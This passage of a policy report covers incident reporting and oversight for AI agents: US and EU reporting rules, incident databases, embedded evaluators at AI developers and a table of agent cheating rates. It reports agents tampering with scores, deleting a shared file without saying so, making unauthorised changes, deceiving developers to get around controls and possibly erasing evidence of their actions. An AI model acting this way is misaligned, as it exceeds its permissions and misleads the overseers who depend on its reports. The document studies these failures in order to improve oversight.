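The order is reassuring, because organisations are mostly starting with jobs where one mistake can do little harm to outsiders. Capped trading, where a mistake can do among the least harm, comes near the start, and high-voltage switching, where it can do the most, comes last.

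Releasing code, which ranks second on both lists, is the main exception. Rollback makes the risk look small to the company, but it doesn't repair customers' crashed computers. Fixing faults in live services has a similar problem, because customers who didn't choose the agent's permissions can lose data.

Home batteries rank seventh by date, but confidence in that ranking is low, and agents could get control of them much sooner than 2028. A company could turn a harmless trial into a risk to the whole grid just by signing up more homes.

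## Where should oversight and incident monitoring concentrate?

Oversight should concentrate on jobs where an organisation has recently let an agent act without human approval and where one mistake could harm many outsiders. It should also cover the few suppliers and model developers that those organisations share. Today's reporting rules mostly depend on the type of harm, such as a crash or a blackout, and a company can usually file a report without mentioning that an AI agent was involved.

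### What organisations must report today

| Event | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Do near misses count? | Would the report show that an agent acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid disturbance (US) | Grid companies to the Department of Energy | One hour for the most serious events, six hours for some others | Attempted attacks can; harmless operating errors mostly don't | Only if the company mentions it |
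| Harm from a medical device (US) | Manufacturers to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Yes, if a repeat could kill or seriously injure someone | It names the device, but not who approved the action |
| Crash of an automated vehicle (US) | Manufacturers and operators to the vehicle safety regulator | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for most others | No | Yes, and whether a person was supervising |
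| Stock exchange outage (US Regulation SCI) | Exchanges and clearing houses to the SEC | At once, with written notice within 24 hours | Minor events go into a quarterly report | Only if the exchange mentions it |
| Financial outage (the EU's DORA) | Banks, insurers and investment firms to their supervisor | Four hours after judging it major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | No, though firms may report serious cyber threats | Only if the firm mentions it |
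| Ordinary software failure (US) | Usually nobody | None | No | There is usually no report |

Only the vehicle crash form reliably records both that software acted and under what authority. US regulators collect these reports when an automated system was driving during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The form also records whether a person was at the wheel, supervising remotely or absent. But nobody has to report a near miss, such as a driverless lorry stopping a metre short of a queue of cars.

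Medical device rules cover near misses better. If an insulin pump calculates a dangerous dose and a nurse catches it, the manufacturer must report the malfunction once it finds out. But hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries, so the manufacturer may never find out. A scheduling program that delays a cancer scan isn't legally a medical device, so these rules don't apply to it.

Regulation SCI doesn't cover ordinary brokers, so it wouldn't require one to report flooding the market with orders as Knight Capital did. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered a much wider range of financial companies since January 2025. A company's final report on an incident must give the root cause, and the standard categories include human error, process failure and system failure. A bank could plausibly file an agent's mistake under any of the three, much as Amazon and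 its employees disagreed about what caused the Kiro outage.

European rules also cover some ordinary software failures. Cloud providers must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. Data protection law treats the accidental deletion of personal data as a breach, which a company must report within 72 hours if it puts people at risk. In either case, the company could leave out that an agent caused the incident.

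Regulators could fix much of this by adding two fields to every incident report form: whether an AI agent took or recommended the action, and whether a person had to approve it. Some companies wouldn't know the answers. A hospital, for example, can't easily tell whether an agent wrote the update that delayed its blood tests. The form should therefore accept "unknown", and frequent "unknown" answers would be a reason to question the supplier.

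### State laws for model developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

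Developers must also report a near miss in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law also protects whistleblowers, which matters because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an unreported incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's threshold would cover failures like the Kiro outage or PocketOS's deleted database, which injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

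An Illinois law that also takes effect at the start of 2027 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor who can read a developer's logs may find incidents that the developer missed or chose not to report.

### The EU AI Act's later dates

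The EU's AI Act covers particular uses of AI as well as the models. Its "high-risk" class includes credit scoring, emergency patient triage, safety components in electricity supply, and much of the AI in medical devices. Most of what agents do today, such as writing ordinary software, quoting for freight and trading shares, falls outside this class.

Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Providers must also account for people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. This is meant to prevent people from approving outputs without checking them, though it may not do so in practice. High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which could show what an agent did even if the incident report left it out.

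Companies don't yet have to comply with most of this, because the EU postponed it in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley gives the current dates:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as credit scoring and critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 |
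| AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The start date for incident reports is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The reporting duty, Article 73, is in a later chapter, so formally it may already apply. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the postponed sections. A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

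Once the reporting duty applies in practice, a provider will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if it involves critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights have to be reported under this rule, because device law already covers injuries.

The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to report near misses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that there is no duty to report an ordinary "incident", such as a sharp fall in accuracy or unexpected behaviour. A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable on that ground only if it is irreversible, for example because it destroyed equipment or permanently erased records. If an agent blacked out a city for six hours without damaging equipment, the provider wouldn't have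 to report it as a disruption, but would have to report it if someone died.

The draft also counts indirect harm. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on that reading, the provider must report the resulting injury. This would cover tools that influence decisions without controlling operations. But the draft excludes harm from a user's unexpected error, and a provider could claim that a user made such an error by giving an agent excessive permissions.

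Incident reports will go to different authorities. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for some sectors. National authorities supervise most others. If one model caused incidents through its developer's own agent and through ten vendors' products, the reports could be spread across authorities in several countries. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission immediately, so the Commission should be able to connect them, as long as each report names the model.

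### What public databases miss

Two public databases record AI incidents even when no law requires a report. One, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects news stories and uses AI to classify them. The other, the AI Incident Database, relies on submissions and human editors. Their entries for the Kiro outage differ.

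The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* states that Kiro made unauthorised changes and caused at least two outages, though Amazon denies the second. It classifies the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which overstates an outage in a tool that shows customers their cloud spending. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) is more cautious, using "reportedly" when it describes Kiro's role. Its five sources are Amazon's rebuttal, three news articles and a blog post, and its editors created the entry almost four months after the outage. Neither database had access to Amazon's logs, so neither can establish what permissions Kiro had or who granted them.

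Both databases depend on press reports, which skews them towards famous companies and striking stories. An outage that led to no customer inquiries appears in both because the Financial Times wrote about it. If a regional hospital's agent delayed 200 scans and the staff quietly rebooked them, journalists would probably not hear of it. The databases are useful for finding examples of failure, but counting their entries by sector would be a poor way to judge where agents do the most harm.

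Specialists' lists have a similar problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests, 21 from Anthropic's published reports on its models, and 3 from OpenAI's publications. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic's share may be large only because it publishes more. No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, but an agent that had done so would be much less likely to appear on the list.

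### How to set priorities

A regulator with a limited budget could rank functions by the harm that goes unreported:

priority = unsupervised actions per year × chance of a serious error × harm per error × chance that nobody reports it

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Driverless lorries | Hospital scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised actions per year | 100,000 trips | 2,000,000 bookings |
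| Chance of a serious error | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Serious errors per year | 2 | 100 |
| Harm per error | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Total harm per year | $4 million | $1 million |
| Chance that nobody reports it | 2% | 90% |
| Unreported harm per year | $80,000 | $900,000 |

New monitoring should concentrate on hospital scheduling before lorries. The lorries do four times as much harm overall, but hospital scheduling does about eleven times as much unreported harm, because a lorry crash is hard to hide and an appointment delayed by a scheduling error looks like any other late appointment. If hospitals had to report these errors and the unreported share fell below 8%, the lorries would become the higher priority. The lorries still need safety work, but regulators can learn of their crashes without new monitoring.

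The last term, the share of errors that go unreported, is the hardest to estimate because there is no record of those errors. A regulator could audit a random sample of bookings and check how many of the errors staff had already reported. If the audit found 40 serious errors and staff had reported 6 of them, about 85% were going unreported. The true share could be higher, because an audit can miss the same subtle errors that staff miss.

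Expected harm also gives little weight to rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion blackout adds only $10,000 to the total, yet few people would treat it like a $10,000 loss. And a function with no agents scores zero until someone deploys one. High-voltage switching could go from zero to the highest score in a day, so regulators would have to recalculate whenever agents get new permissions.

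### The busiest agents or the worst dangers

Software is the best place to monitor if the aim is to collect as many cases as possible, because agents take more actions there than anywhere else and their tools can log every one. Before connecting an agent to its patient records, a hospital could learn how agents fail from a good study of the actions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocks.

But most of what these agents do is reversible and can't hurt anyone. A regulator that focused on where agents are most active would spend most of its time on edits to unreleased code.

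Oversight focused on the worst possible harm would concentrate instead on high-voltage switching and hospital wards. It makes sense to prepare there before an agent fails, because a failure could black out a city. But agents control almost nothing in these places yet, so there is little to monitor. Control rooms also have much stricter reporting than software companies. The useful work for now takes little effort, such as changing the reporting forms and deciding who would investigate, and it should be done before the first agent switches a power line.

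### Shared suppliers and model developers

A fault at a shared supplier can reach thousands of organisations at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. Such suppliers are also few enough for a regulator to know each of them well. The same is true of the companies that develop the models.

Many risks appear inside the company developing a model before customers get it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of the model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outside evaluators need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo would gain work from such a policy, but its point about timing is sound.

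A developer doesn't know how its customers set permissions, though. An evaluator at Anthropic could have learned a lot about Claude without finding the access token in PocketOS's files. Monitoring developers can therefore show how a model tends to behave, but someone else has to check what each organisation has given it access to.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began admitting outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic went first and has given METR the most access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

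That is a clear improvement on the previous arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. It didn't do so, but readers had to trust that it wouldn't have blocked a harsher review.

Redactions still limit what the public learns, as they did in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, so readers can see how much they are missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

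OpenAI's version is more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining models during training and internal use, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

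Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks from early December. They can read models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier tests, and OpenAI decides whether they see anything more. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

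The ban on discussing internal models is the worst of these terms, because those models can cause trouble before outsiders know they exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also finds that the pilot falls short of his promise.

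Embedded evaluators are still the best source of information about near misses inside these companies. An evaluator with the right to read the logs could check, for example, California's allegation that OpenAI disclosed only some of its losses of control over agents. But companies grant this access voluntarily, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. A law guaranteeing access would remove that reason.

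### Cheating rates for buyers

Buyers can't station staff at OpenAI, but they can compare models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it takes a shortcut that appears to complete the task, such as tampering with the score, or if it crosses a boundary along the way.

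| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

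*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. In a real company, the other team would have found its file missing and might never have known why.

The test has only 25 scenarios, so a buyer shouldn't choose between two models because of a gap of 0.3 percentage points, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to matter. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer isn't enough. A hospital or a broker should ask its vendor which model the agent runs on and require notice before the vendor changes it.

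A model's accident rate can differ from its cheating rate because accidents also come from ordinary errors, such as misreading a drug name. The harm from cheating also depends on what the model can do, and even frequent cheating may do little harm if the model can only draft emails. Tests may also miss some cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures cheating with an automated monitor and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can overlook cases.

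### The moment approval ends

The best time to look closely is when an organisation stops requiring approval for an agent's actions, because it can still easily change the agent's permissions. Under a simple notification scheme, an organisation would tell its regulator before letting an agent act alone in a high-leverage function, such as releasing software to hospitals or controlling a large fleet of home batteries. The notice would list what the agent could do, the limits on it and who could stop it. The organisation would then report every serious error and near miss for the first few months.

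Utah already does something close to this in its prescribing pilots, where doctors check fewer cases as an AI builds a record. Suppliers could give notice on behalf of many customers. For example, one notice from Anthropic could have covered every subscriber affected by Claude Code's new default in August 2026.

The main objection is that approval often ends without anyone deciding to end it. PocketOS never chose to let an agent delete its database, and a reviewer who approves everything unread has given up control without changing a setting. Companies might also keep a reviewer in name only to avoid the paperwork. A regulator could partly address this by treating approval as absent when reviewers almost never refuse and take only seconds to decide, unless the organisation can show that its reviewers catch planted errors.

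This approach would still miss accidental access like PocketOS's, which only better control of passwords and tokens can prevent. Even so, it directs attention to new risks when they begin, whereas monitoring where agents are most numerous would mostly find harmless activity, and monitoring where the possible harm is worst would mostly find functions with no agents. It works best alongside evaluators at the model developers, who can warn that a model cheats before an organisation gives it control.

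### What a useful record contains

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent misreads a code and moves 14 urgent scans to the following month. A clerk notices two hours later and moves them back. Nobody comes to harm, so in most places nobody would have to tell a regulator. A record that other hospitals could learn from would include:

- **The event:** the agent moved 14 urgent scans at 7:10 a.m., and the clerk reversed it at 9:15.
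- **The agent:** its vendor, the underlying model and the version of each.
- **Its authority:** it could move any booking without approval, and the hospital had granted that permission three weeks earlier.
- **Human oversight:** a clerk could stop the agent but wasn't watching when it acted.
- **Detection:** the clerk noticed by chance, and no alarm went off.
- **Outcome:** no patient had missed a scan, but two could have faced a dangerous delay.
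- **Reach:** 60 other hospitals use the same agent with the same codes.
- **Evidence:** the hospital has kept the original log of the agent's actions.

The most obvious gap in the public records of the Kiro outage is what the agent had the authority to do. The agent's reach is just as important, because a regulator needs to know whether to contact one hospital or 61. The log matters more than any explanation the agent gives afterwards. The EU's rules sensibly require a provider to tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Otherwise a routine model update could destroy the evidence.

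### Cost, confidentiality and fear of blame

Writing a full report on every near miss would be unworkable. If each of the 21,000 actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August took half an hour to write up, that month's reports would take 10,500 hours, or more than 60 people working full time. Companies could instead report totals by type and write full accounts of a random sample, plus every case that could have caused serious harm.

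Confidentiality is a fair but manageable concern. An incident report may describe a security flaw that criminals could use, or contain details about patients. A regulator can remove the patients' names and withhold the flaw until the supplier has fixed it. California exempts SB 53 reports from public records requests and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. Companies will also want to hide embarrassing facts, so the regulator should decide what stays secret.

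Fear of blame is harder to deal with, and aviation has the best-known answer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about how low they could fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

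The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which can't fine anyone or take away a licence. NASA removes names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has received over two million reports.

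AI companies and their customers have less reason to report hazards than pilots do. A pilot may run into an unreported hazard again, but a software vendor may keep its customers by staying quiet. A voluntary system would therefore receive too few reports from the companies that most need watching, and it couldn't give reliable error rates. Companies should be required to report serious harm to a regulator with the power to punish them, and a separate body without that power should collect reports of near misses.

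Protection for near-miss reports shouldn't stop victims from proving their case. Since 2005, US law has generally protected analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations from use in lawsuits, but it doesn't protect patients' original medical records. The same division would suit AI agents, because a company could speak frankly in its report and an injured person's lawyer could still get the agent's log.
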